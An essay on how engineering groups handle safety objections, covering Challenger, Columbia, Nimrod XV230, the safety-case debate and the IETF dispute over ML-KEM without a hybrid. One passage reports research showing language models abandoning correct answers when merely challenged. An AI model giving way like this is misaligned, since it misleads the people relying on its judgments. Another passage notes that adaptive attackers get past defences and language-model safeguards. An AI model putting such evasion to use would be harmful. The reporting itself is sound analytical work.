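The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned that cold rings might seal too slowly. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past some of them. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F.

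Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes the telephone conference that followed. Someone asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't, because he still lacked the data he had been seeking since October on how well cold rings spring back. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation. Thiokol's managers then left the call for half an hour to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol approved the launch.

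Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening its staff instead tried to prove that the motor would not work, and failed. He said he didn't realise until days later that the roles had switched. The change was easy to miss because asking an engineer for data sounds like ordinary rigour, and nobody said that the burden of proof had moved.

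The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could not have met this demand even though they were right to worry. Five of the boosters' six joints of this type held, so any proof that the cold would make every joint fail would have been wrong.

NASA was entitled to ask for evidence, but its absence should have counted against the launch. The joint had never flown at close to 26°F, so nobody could show it was safe at that temperature. Hardy had also said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

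### Answering a different claim

During the same call, someone replied to Boisjoly that soot had also leaked past a ring on a flight launched at 75°F (24°C). This was true, but it didn't refute his claim, which was that cold makes leaks worse, not that they happen only in the cold. He had inspected the boosters from both flights and found much more soot, as black as coal, on those from the colder launch.

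A reply of this kind persuades people because it is accurate and on the right subject. It also left Boisjoly defending a claim he hadn't made. Another reason the comparison was misleading is that it left out flights without damage. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident looked at all the earlier flights, it found a much clearer pattern.

| Temperature of the O-rings | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the rings |
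|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The people on the call could have calculated this from records that NASA and Thiokol already had. The result would have answered the claim that temperature didn't matter, although they couldn't have used it to predict exactly what would happen at 26°F.

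### Treating survival as proof

By the time of that call, NASA had known about the joint for years. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged ring, NASA formally restricted further launches until it dealt with the problem. The manager of the booster project then waived the restriction for six flights in a row, and each safe return probably made the next waiver easier to sign.

NASA reasoned in much the same way about the foam insulation on the shuttle's external fuel tank. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had come off the tank during launch and broken the front edge of the left wing. The shuttle's original design rules prohibited such debris, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. Each flight left an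 average of 143 marks on the heat-resistant tiles, and NASA's staff gradually came to treat them as a maintenance job.

In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off a space shuttle's external tank, from the same area that would shed foam on Columbia's last flight. NASA asked the tank's managers to find the cause but let the deadline slip until after the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's. One of its written reasons for continuing to fly was that lost foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.

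Such a record is worth something. If foam had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying a shuttle on each flight, 112 flights without such a disaster would be almost impossible. But if the chance were 1 in 50, a run that long would still happen about one time in ten:

(1 − 0.02)¹¹² ≈ 0.10

The record therefore couldn't rule out a risk that nobody at NASA would have accepted. The calculation also favors NASA, because it counts every safe landing as a success, including those where the foam left large gouges. NASA took these near misses as reassurance, when they should have made it more worried about the next flight.

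In March 2000, a team that NASA had asked to review shuttle safety warned against accepting risk merely because earlier flights had succeeded. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later listed the same habit among the accident's organisational causes, writing that NASA had relied on past success instead of testing to understand why parts did not perform as required.

People who can recognise a weak answer don't always object to it at the time. Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's last flight, had attended the meeting that accepted the reasons for flying and did not question them there. While Columbia was in orbit, she wrote in an email that the rationale "was lousy then and still is". NASA was under pressure to bring a space station crew home and keep to its construction schedule, which may explain why she and others let the argument pass.

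### Patching the reported instance

The first known loss of foam from that part of the tank was in 1983. NASA's rules required the responsible managers to resolve such a problem before the next launch or prove that it was not dangerous. They declared it resolved once workers had repaired the shuttle's damaged tiles. The papers for the next launch did not mention correcting the cause of the foam loss.

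Repairing the damage without fixing its cause is a tempting answer because the repair is real and a photograph can show it. A manager scanning a list of open problems sees that the work is finished, and has to read the details to notice that the cause remains.

After another loss in 1990, engineers did look for a cause. They thought gas trapped in the foam was building up pressure, so they made small holes to let it out. This was a better kind of answer, but nobody had established that trapped gas was to blame. The foam came off again in 1992, and investigators' experiments in 2003 suggested that other mechanisms might be at work. A repair aimed at the wrong cause can do more harm than an obvious patch, because people stop looking for the real cause.

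### Relying on authority or numbers

NASA's reasons for flying in 2002 fitted on two slides. One reason was that "experienced practitioners", each with more than 20 years in the job, had done all the foam work on the relevant part of the tank. The slide explicitly included tank 115, which had just lost foam. The workers' experience had not prevented that loss, so it was no reason to expect a better result next time. Another reason on the slide was that foam was no more and no less likely to come off than before, but the investigators observed that this also meant it was just as likely to.

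NASA's safety office also gave a 99% probability that foam would not come off the same area. It had started counting after an earlier loss, so it left out three known cases. It also treated the left and right sides of the tank as equally likely to shed foam, although nobody had ever seen foam come off the right side. The 99% presumably came from one loss in 61 flights with two sides each, which is one in 122, or 0.8%. The investigators counted only flights with good enough photographs of the left side and found seven losses in 72 flights, or about 10%.

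The 99% figure was therefore too optimistic by a factor of about ten, but it would have been hard to dispute in a meeting. An engineer who says "I think it's more likely than that" is answering a calculation with only a feeling. A better response is to ask what the safety office counted and when it started counting, which doesn't require a rival figure. An opinion based on experience is also hard to dispute unless the expert gives a reason that other people can check.

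### Using a model outside its tested range

The day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw on film that foam had hit the wing. Engineers estimated the damage with Crater, a formula that calculates how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's tiles. It uses the debris's size, density and speed, and the tile's strength and density. Engineers had fitted the formula to tests with small pieces of foam, ice and metal.

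| Property of the debris | Range in which engineers had checked Crater | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The density and speed were within the tested range, but the piece was about 400 times larger than anything in the tests. The engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here, but did not consult more experienced colleagues.

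Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this partly because they believed Crater usually predicted more damage than occurred. But their evidence for this came only from tests with small debris. Nobody knew whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece 400 times larger, so this reason for discounting the prediction was no more reliable than the prediction itself. Crater was also a formula for tile damage, and the foam had hit the wing's front edge, which was made of a different material.

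Using Crater was defensible because more sophisticated programs would have taken too long to set up, but the result should have led to further investigation. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers refused the request.

People are likely to trust a model that has worked well for years, and the software still runs when someone enters a value outside the range the model was tested on. Whoever presents a result should therefore show the tested range next to it, as in the table.

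### Citing an untested safeguard

After the accident, the investigators also examined the shuttle's bolt catchers, devices meant to trap fragments of the bolts that released the boosters. According to Spaceflight Now, they found that NASA had certified the catchers by extrapolating from tests of similar ones and had never tested the hardware it flew. When the investigators tested a few, the catchers fell short of the required safety margin.

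A tested safeguard can still be weak if the tests were too easy. Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, provides unusually good figures on this. Researchers had found that an attacker could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people would barely notice. Others then published defences, with results showing that attacks on the defended classifiers mostly failed.

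*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that were meant to make classifiers harder to fool. Seven depended on an effect that hindered the usual attack programs without making the classifier itself much harder to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. They used the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen, so nobody could dismiss the results as out of scope.

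By 2020 designers knew about this problem, and many were trying to test their defences against attackers who adapt to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences whose designers had attempted such tests, and got past all of them. This suggests that knowing how to test a defence is not enough, though the thirteen were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that every published defence was worthless. Research in 2025 and 2026 found that language model safeguards that did well in their designers' tests also often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

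One likely reason is that designers stop testing when an attack fails, because they hoped it would. An attacker would treat the failure as a problem to solve. The pump company relies on key-holders to notice a file that nobody has approved. It could test this by having someone who knows the signing procedure well slip a harmless unapproved file into a busy afternoon's work, while making sure the file can never reach the controllers' owners. If two key-holders sign it, they are not carrying out the check in the written procedure.

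### Paperwork in place of analysis

In September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes a passage from the review saying that the Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. According to the findings reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Because the Nimrod had flown successfully for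 30 years, the people involved widely assumed that it was "safe anyway", so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise.

Marking a hazard as open is honest, and every safety case has open hazards while people are working on it. The mistake was to treat the document as finished while so many remained. Because the company and its customer believed the aircraft was safe, they treated an open hazard as a gap in the document to fill in later, rather than a reason to inspect the aircraft.

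A long document looks like careful work, and few readers have time to check whether it is. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists other faults that Haddon-Cave found in many of the Ministry's safety cases. These safety cases were too long and obscurely written, and they failed to concentrate on the major hazards. The Ministry also routinely paid outside consultants to write them. All of this makes it harder for a reviewer to find the parts that matter.

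Shortening the document isn't enough, as NASA's two slides about the foam show. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech that his review had also recommended discouraging widespread use of PowerPoint. A reviewer can instead pick a few serious hazards and ask what the team discovered about each, who went to look, and what they changed. If the team answers each time by naming another document, perhaps nobody did the analysis.

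### The dispute over safety cases

The Nimrod disaster is a large part of the debate over whether safety cases are a good idea. Their best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA-Sec and wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) highlights two of her criticisms that match Haddon-Cave's findings. One is confirmation bias, here meaning looking mainly for evidence that the system is safe. The other is that developers often assemble the argument after finishing the design, too late for it to influence the system much.

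Leveson prefers regulators to require specific safety processes. Leveson (2014) argued in *NYTimes*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because developers cannot choose what information the regulator sees.

Some replies defend safety cases by pointing to the people who check them. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, agrees that confirmation bias is a real problem and says this is why British and Australian regulators of offshore oil and gas challenge each safety case rigorously. He also thinks Leveson gives too much weight to the Nimrod safety case, a seriously flawed example. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that the published North Sea figures do not support her claim.

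Wilkinson spent ten years regulating the North Sea under this system and helped set up Australia's regulator, so he was partly defending his own work. But he makes a good point that even if offshore platforms have more accidents than, say, nuclear submarines, the difference may come from the kind of work rather than the paperwork. He also points out that requiring a process doesn't remove the need to argue for safety, because a regulator who writes the rules is in effect claiming that anyone who follows them will be safe.

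Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reject some of the criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that developers only write safety cases at the end. They accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry and that the evidence for safety cases is poor, consisting largely of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of successful projects. But the same is true of most safety work, and they think the useful question is whether safety cases are better than the alternatives for the same money.

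A third position is to keep the argument but reverse it. In the same thread as Leveson, Squair (2014) wrote that he would trust safety cases more if critics with no stake in the system reviewed them ruthlessly, and more still if they argued that the system was unsafe. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system used in cars and other safety-critical products, tried something similar. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company prepared assurance cases for the operating system in six different years between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the auditors. In 2018 the company asked its engineers to record every reason they could think of to doubt that the system was safe. They found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed.

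One of these problems is also relevant to Leveson's proposal. QNX required programmers to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted a change for review. In earlier years the company asked whether programmers were following this rule, and both the programmers and an audit of random samples indicated that they were. In 2018 it asked instead whether anyone could think of an occasion when they hadn't. Some programmers then said that people did not always publish new results after revising a change. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report. So even when a process is compulsory, somebody has to check whether people follow it, and that check can suffer from confirmation bias too.

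The exercise also cast doubt on QNX's method of testing its system by deliberately introducing faults. The engineers could not show that these faults were like the random errors that occur in real use. The company has since tried to make the tests more realistic.

Hobbs is describing his own company's work, and there was no comparison group. Engineers reviewing a familiar product for the seventh time might have found new problems with any method, and he acknowledges that an ordinary audit could have found every problem he describes. But changing the question took little effort, and Leveson's criticism is a good reason to expect it to help. The evidence seems to favour keeping the written argument and assigning someone to attack it.

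### How often weak reasoning passes

Nobody has good figures for how many safety arguments contain bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports fallacies in all three of the real arguments it examined, which concerned air traffic and the storage of nuclear waste. Some passages left out important evidence, and in others the evidence supported a different conclusion from the one the writers drew.

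Three arguments are too few to estimate a rate, and readers can disagree about whether a passage contains a fallacy or is just badly written. Still, the writers were professionals and presumably expected close scrutiny. The six assurance cases at QNX are similar evidence, since auditors had approved them all.

Language models can give way too easily when they judge answers, although fatigue and launch dates don't affect them as they do human reviewers. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban and colleagues asked ten models to classify texts and then questioned their answers without giving any new evidence. The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. Newer models may well give way less easily.

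Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied when models give in to disagreement. Models were more likely to accept a mistaken rebuttal when a user offered it in reply to their answer than when they judged the two positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made a rebuttal more persuasive even if its conclusion was wrong. Casual disagreement, even without reasons, also swayed models more than formal criticism did.

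The experiments used general questions, so they don't show how often a model would accept a bad answer to a security objection, but they do suggest how to set up the task. If the pump company has a model review the objections and then lets its engineers argue with it, the engineers will probably win some arguments they should have lost. The company could instead give a fresh copy of the model the objection and the answer together, without saying who wrote which, and ask what would have to be true for each side to be right. If the engineers disagree with the verdict, they can improve the written answer and submit it with the objection to another fresh copy.

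Reviewers can also drop an objection because the reply sounds confident, particularly late in a long meeting. It helps if they have already written down what result would change their minds.

### Demanding too much of an answer

If designers had to answer every doubt before a design could go ahead, as the Challenger and Columbia accidents might suggest, nothing would be built. Barrett and colleagues expect some doubt to remain in any typical safety case. Answering the remaining doubts also uses money and attention that could go to other safety work. Wilkinson quotes a review of the British system in which a few offshore companies suggested that the cost of safety cases could make it uneconomic to keep operating.

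Waiting for certainty does the most harm when the new design would replace something worse. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled what would happen if the United States allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, or waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. The calculation assumes that the cars really are 10% safer, which is usually what the two sides dispute.

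This argument would not have justified launching Challenger in 1986. The shuttle could have waited on the ground for warmer weather without putting its crew at risk, and NASA would have lost only time and money. The burden of proof should therefore depend on what happens if everyone waits.

The pump company can roughly compare the risk of delay with the benefit of a repair. Suppose the old controllers, which accept a single signature, have a 2% chance each year of installing a malicious update, and the new design has a 0.2% chance. Delaying the new controllers by six months adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk. Suppose also that one objection is still open, and that if it is right, a repair would lower the new design's risk by 0.1 points a year, or 1.5 points over fifteen years. If the company were sure the objection was right, it should wait and make the repair. If it gives the objection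 one chance in four of being right, the expected benefit of waiting is less than 0.4 points, so it should install the new controllers and keep investigating, especially if it could still make the repair later.

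## Closing an objection when the objector still disagrees

Suppose the pump company adopts the random delay of up to a week before each controller installs an update. An engineer at a water utility objects that some pumps will then run with a known flaw for days after a fix exists. The company acknowledges this but keeps the delay to protect against malicious updates. The engineer still thinks the delay is a mistake. Requiring everyone's agreement would let one stubborn person stop the project, but simply outvoting the engineer may mean overriding a correct objection.

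### Addressed and accommodated

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards, has no members and so no list of voters. Its working groups aim instead for what they call rough consensus. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, explains the idea in a document usually known by its number, RFC 7282. (RFCs are the series in which the IETF publishes its standards and other technical documents.)

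In Resnick's account, a group has to address every objection but doesn't have to accommodate every one. Accommodating an objection means changing the design to satisfy it, while addressing it means considering it properly and then either making that change or finding good enough reasons not to. In his example, someone objects that protocol Y is simpler and more elegant than protocol X. The others agree, but they already have a great deal of working code similar to X, and they think an untested protocol is more likely to leave different makers' equipment unable to communicate. Because the group has weighed the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus for X even if the objector is still unhappy.

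Resnick also separates unappealing choices from truly problematic ones. A chair who asks "Is everyone OK with choice A?" will hear from everyone who preferred something else. Asking "Can anyone not live with choice A?" is more likely to draw only people who think A cannot work, and the chair should then ask them why. The utility's engineer might find a week's delay unappealing. If the law required utilities to install urgent fixes within two days, the same delay would be truly problematic, and the company would need to know that before closing the objection.

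### What the chair has to do

Before overriding an objector, the chair has to be satisfied that the group took the objection seriously and worked out what would happen if the design stayed the same. The chair also has to judge, with help from other experts if necessary, whether the design still meets its technical requirements. The objector should get a reasoned explanation and can appeal, and a technical error is always a valid ground for appeal.

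Resnick says the chair shouldn't settle an objection by counting heads. Groups sometimes hum for or against a proposal instead of raising their hands, but the hum is only supposed to show the chair where to start the discussion. If a hundred people support a protocol and five point out that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody deals with the congestion. In the opposite case, a handful of experts answer an objection, and the objector then recruits a hundred colleagues to repeat it. If the chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply, Resnick thinks the chair may declare rough consensus against the hundred, though he admits that this would be an extremely hard decision.

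When the chair decides whether an objection has been answered, instead of counting supporters, it is difficult to win by recruiting them, but the chair has a lot of power. A chair who knows enough to judge a technical answer probably already has an opinion about it, and can easily mistake being personally convinced for the group having answered the objection. The main protection is the right of appeal, so it matters whether the people who hear appeals examine the substance. RFC 7282 is also informational and doesn't change the IETF's rules. RFC 2418, an older document that does set out procedure, says that 51% is not rough consensus and that 99% is better than rough, which encourages people to count supporters.

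### Agreement that leaves the problem in place

An objector may stop objecting without getting an answer. Resnick calls it capitulation when people still think a proposal has a serious flaw but are too tired to go on arguing. A chair who wants agreement will be relieved, but the flaw is still there. Resnick therefore wants the group to answer a serious objection even if the person who raised it has left.

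In horse-trading, two people each drop their objection to the other's proposal. Both proposals go ahead, leaving the group with two unanswered objections where it might have had one. At the pump company, the engineer responsible for signing might drop the complaint about the delay if the factory drops its complaint about the recovery keys. The meeting would end sooner, but nobody would have examined either problem.

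### ML-KEM alone or in a hybrid

A dispute in the IETF's working group on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, tested these principles in 2025 and 2026. A browser and a server must agree on a secret key when they connect, and they have usually done so with elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard that Chen's mistaken algorithm had seemed to threaten indirectly, is meant to withstand such a computer.

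With ML-KEM, the browser creates a pair of keys and sends the server the public one. The server uses it to produce a secret and a scrambled version of that secret, then sends back the scrambled version. The browser recovers the secret with its private key. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies how TLS uses this secret in place of the elliptic-curve one. A hybrid runs both methods and derives the connection's key from the two secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods.

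| What the attacker can break | Elliptic curves alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| ML-KEM | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| Both | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The second row is the reason for the dispute. It matters even for connections made today, because an attacker can record them and decrypt them years later if someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM. In the most common hybrid, the extra protection adds only 32 bytes of key material to the browser's message, for a total of 1,216 bytes compared with 1,184 for the same version of ML-KEM alone.

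### The objectors' case

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who helped found post-quantum cryptography, has opposed Connolly's draft from the start. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) points to SIKE, the scheme that was broken on an ordinary computer in 2022. An earlier experiment had used SIKE on tens of millions of real TLS connections, but only in hybrids with elliptic curves. When SIKE failed, the elliptic curves still protected those connections as they would have without SIKE.

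Bernstein also calculates that 48% of the 69 schemes that entered NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017 have since been broken, as have 36% of those that NIST selected for the second round. These figures are a good reason for caution about new schemes, but they probably exaggerate the risk to ML-KEM, which has survived many more years of attention than most of the schemes that failed.

Bernstein's other main argument is that the US National Security Agency (NSA) is pushing the IETF to endorse weakened cryptography. The NSA did promote Dual EC, a random number generator with a back door, so its support is a reason to examine a proposal more closely. But that support doesn't show that anything is wrong with ML-KEM, which came out of an open international competition. In *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026), he adds that the draft violates the working group's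 charter and the IETF's policy of resisting mass surveillance.

A hybrid stays secure if either of its parts does. Nadim Kobeissi, who worked on formal proofs of TLS 1.3's security, made the narrower objection that the draft gives up this guarantee without naming a situation in which a hybrid would be technically impossible. Kobeissi also called the draft's stated motivation circular, because it amounted to saying that people who want ML-KEM alone need it.

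*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Tanja Lange, another cryptographer, worried that readers would treat any RFC as an endorsement, whatever was written about it in a registry. On July 6, 2026, Lange wrote that the group had addressed none of her concerns.

### The case for publishing

Dukhovni (2026), *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, presents the draft as a stable description of how to use ML-KEM alone, for people who have already chosen to. Most supporters did not argue that this choice is safer. The identifiers that TLS software needs to use ML-KEM alone were already in the official registry, and some products already used them. If the IETF published nothing, those products would still exist, but their makers would have no agreed instructions or warnings to follow.

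Supporters also wanted to serve customers whose rules call for ML-KEM without elliptic curves. Some wanted simpler software with one method to maintain. Paul Wouters, the IETF area director responsible for the group, added that elliptic curves will offer little or no protection once large quantum computers exist, so engineers could benefit from gaining experience now in working without them.

John Mattsson of Ericsson gave a more specific reason in the thread that ended with the chairs' verdict (Salowey, 2025, *WG Last Call*). Some older network equipment drops a connection if the browser's first message doesn't fit in one packet. The smallest version of ML-KEM needs only 800 bytes and would get through. Mattsson also pointed out that a hybrid using that version would need only 832, but nobody had standardised it, and he thought it would take years to reach the software that telecom networks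 use. This partly answers Kobeissi's request for a practical need, though it is also an argument for standardising another hybrid.

### Three last calls

The working group first had to decide whether to adopt the draft as a group project. Wouters later counted 23 people for adoption, 6 against and 1 undecided. In April 2025 the chairs announced that they seemed to have consensus. Connolly, one of the group's three chairs, took no part in the decision because she wrote the draft.

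In *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, Bernstein asked the other two to explain how they had evaluated consensus. In the same discussion, Rob Sayre thought Bernstein's numbered points deserved answers even if people still disagreed afterwards, which is close to Resnick's view.

A last call is a final request for objections before a document moves on. The group held three.

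| Last call | What the chairs asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Is the draft ready to publish? | No consensus to publish it as it stood |
| February 2026 | Does the new text satisfy those who asked for it, and do they support publication? | The chairs did not declare consensus |
| June to July 2026 | Should the group publish such a document at all? | Rough consensus to publish |

After the first call, Salowey reported that the largest group of participants wanted to publish the draft unchanged, a significant number wanted changes, and a small but vocal group wanted no document. The chairs asked for text acknowledging reasons to prefer hybrids.

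In February, Wouters told the group that the draft had passed the first call on condition that Connolly add some clarifying text. Kobeissi replied, correctly, that the chairs had not written this in December. The difference mattered because if the draft had passed, the group only had to check the new text in the February call, but if it hadn't, objections to the whole document were still open.

Andrew Lee wrote in the same thread as Dukhovni that the February call went 22 to 21 against publication and that the chairs never released a count. Bernstein also lists 22 objectors. In a blog post (cr.yp.to, 2026), he compares the chairs to referees who hide the scoreboard and order another match whenever the wrong team wins.

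The comparison is unfair to the idea of rough consensus, which is not supposed to depend on counting supporters. But Bernstein has a better argument about repeated consensus calls. Each call makes dissenters state their objections again, and some will get tired and give up, which a chair could mistake for agreement. Repeated calls would do less harm if the chairs carried every unanswered objection forward themselves.

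The chairs justified the third call by what had changed since February. In Salowey (2026), *WG Last Call*, they list four developments:

- The group had agreed to mark the most common hybrid as recommended in the official registry, while ML-KEM alone would stay unmarked.
- The new edition of TLS 1.3 would forbid using the same key material for more than one connection, where the old one only advised against it.
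- Kobeissi had updated a formal model of TLS, which supported earlier findings that ML-KEM is secure there and that a hybrid survives the failure of one part.
- Three other standards bodies, including the one responsible for mobile phone networks, had sent statements that the chairs took as support for publication.

They then asked people to say whether they supported publication and not to discuss it further, since most of the arguments had already come up many times. Their impatience is understandable, but a request for support without discussion is very close to a vote, and people treated it as one. Lee urged readers of another mailing list to take part, pointing them to instructions on Bernstein's website, and complained that an NSA employee had voted the other way.

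On July 19 the chairs declared rough consensus. Ivezic reports that they put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had reached that figure. Salowey replied that the emails were public and that the chairs would not release further analysis.

About 79% of those who took a side in the adoption call were in favour, compared with 49% in February by Lee's count and roughly 70% of a selected group in July. The arguments about hybrids changed little in that time. The figures depended mainly on the question and on who answered it, which is a good reason not to rely on them.

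### What the appeals decided

Bernstein challenged the adoption decision at every level of the IETF. A complaint goes first to an area director, then to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves documents, and then to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB).

| Complaint | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Area directors, June 2025 | Wouters declined to process it |
| IESG, August 2025 | Denied without a decision on whether there had been consensus |
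| IESG, October 2025 | The IESG asked Wouters to answer that question, and he upheld the chairs |
| IESG, January 2026 | Did not settle the matter, and Bernstein went to the IAB in April |
| IAB, 2026 | The IAB denied his most recent appeal on June 30, according to Ivezic |

The first refusal was mostly about copyright. Bernstein's complaint contained a paragraph denying that the IETF could publish modified versions of it, but IETF rules give the organisation that right over anything participants submit. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG agreed that Wouters could ask Bernstein to clarify this before going further, and told Bernstein to file again within two weeks.

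An organisation can reasonably insist on its rules for submissions, and Bernstein could have removed the paragraph in June. But almost five months passed before anyone who heard the complaint ruled on its main question. On October 31 the IESG reduced the complaint to one sentence, asking whether the chairs had appropriately called rough consensus. This was sensible, but the IESG could have done it in August.

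The IESG then gave the question to Wouters, who, according to Bernstein, had already said that there was clearly consensus. Wouters replied within a day. His answer may well have been correct, but an appeal protects the objector much less when the person deciding it has already taken a side. The IESG could have asked an area director from another field.

By October 2025 the chairs had also restricted Bernstein's mailing-list posts for 30 days, citing disruptive behaviour. A group sometimes has to do this to keep working, but the restriction doesn't answer the person's technical objections, so somebody else has to make sure they aren't dropped.

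In *WG Last Call*, Nico Williams still disagreed with the adoption decision he had argued against, but he accepted it. He thought that people who had lost that argument could not hold up publication merely because they wanted a different result. Without some rule like this, a group might never finish its work. But the rule should apply only to the procedural decision, not to a security flaw that somebody might still demonstrate.

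### The technical question and the quality of the answers

Hardly anyone in the dispute denied that hybrids are currently the better general choice, and the group itself recommends them. The participants disagreed about whether to publish instructions for an option the group does not recommend. The answer depends partly on how readers behave. Lange's prediction could be tested, for example by showing the registry and the RFC to people who buy network equipment and asking what they think the IETF recommends.

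Chairs can reach a sound decision and still explain it badly, so the quality of the answers is a separate matter. The main objections had very different outcomes.

| Objection | What the group did |
|---|---|
| The draft allows key reuse, which could weaken security | Accommodated it by forbidding reuse in TLS 1.3 |
| The draft promotes ML-KEM alone | Accommodated it by dropping the section on motivation |
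| ML-KEM reveals output from the sender's random number generator | Accommodated it with a warning |
| Readers will mistake an RFC for an endorsement | Partly accommodated it by explaining the registry's markings |
| There is no good reason to give up the second layer of protection | Did not accommodate it |

Some of these changes satisfied critics. In February Dukhovni suggested removing the draft's "soft advocacy", and the later versions omit it. Ivezic reports that Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for a formal analysis, considered his technical objections resolved but gave no opinion on publication.

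The random number objection was true, but it was not specific to using ML-KEM alone. Someone replied to Lee that TLS already exposes random numbers elsewhere in a connection. A hybrid also contains ML-KEM, so it would reveal the same output. The group's warning took one paragraph and may help people writing the software.

The final text is less helpful about hybrids. Connolly states that a hybrid stays secure as long as one of its parts is unbroken, and refers readers to the registry for the IETF's current advice. The registry marks standalone ML-KEM with an N, which means the IETF has made no statement about its suitability. Readers discover that the group prefers the hybrid only if they look that up too and see its Y. One sentence recommending hybrids for general use would have been clearer and met more of Lange's objection.

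Wouters did give reasons in November 2025 for not accommodating the remaining objection. He wrote that ML-KEM has no known basic flaw, that TLS still permits elliptic curves alone, that hybrids add some complexity, and that the draft does not recommend ML-KEM alone. He also thought that the group should not base its decision on how outsiders might interpret an RFC. Each point is disputable, and with the last he dismisses Lange's worry without showing it to be wrong. But he gave the kind of reasoned explanation that Resnick asks for. Bernstein replied that Wouters had not answered his complaint point by point or defined consensus.

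The July decision was harder to defend. Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm that advises on quantum threats, thinks the group reached a defensible answer but that the chairs never explained how they chose the experts behind their figure of 7 in 10, or why they judged each main objection answered. This criticism seems right. Resnick suggests that a chair who thinks a group is ready should name the outstanding objections, say how the group has answered each one, and ask whether anyone has another. The chairs could have done this in a page without giving any figures. Instead, they published a proportion and then refused to explain it, which invited an avoidable argument about counting.

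The IESG then asked the whole IETF for comments on the draft by August 13, in its *Last Call* (2026). By October the IESG had approved the draft, and it was in the queue of the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication. In early November it was still waiting for an editor.

### Dissent inside an agency

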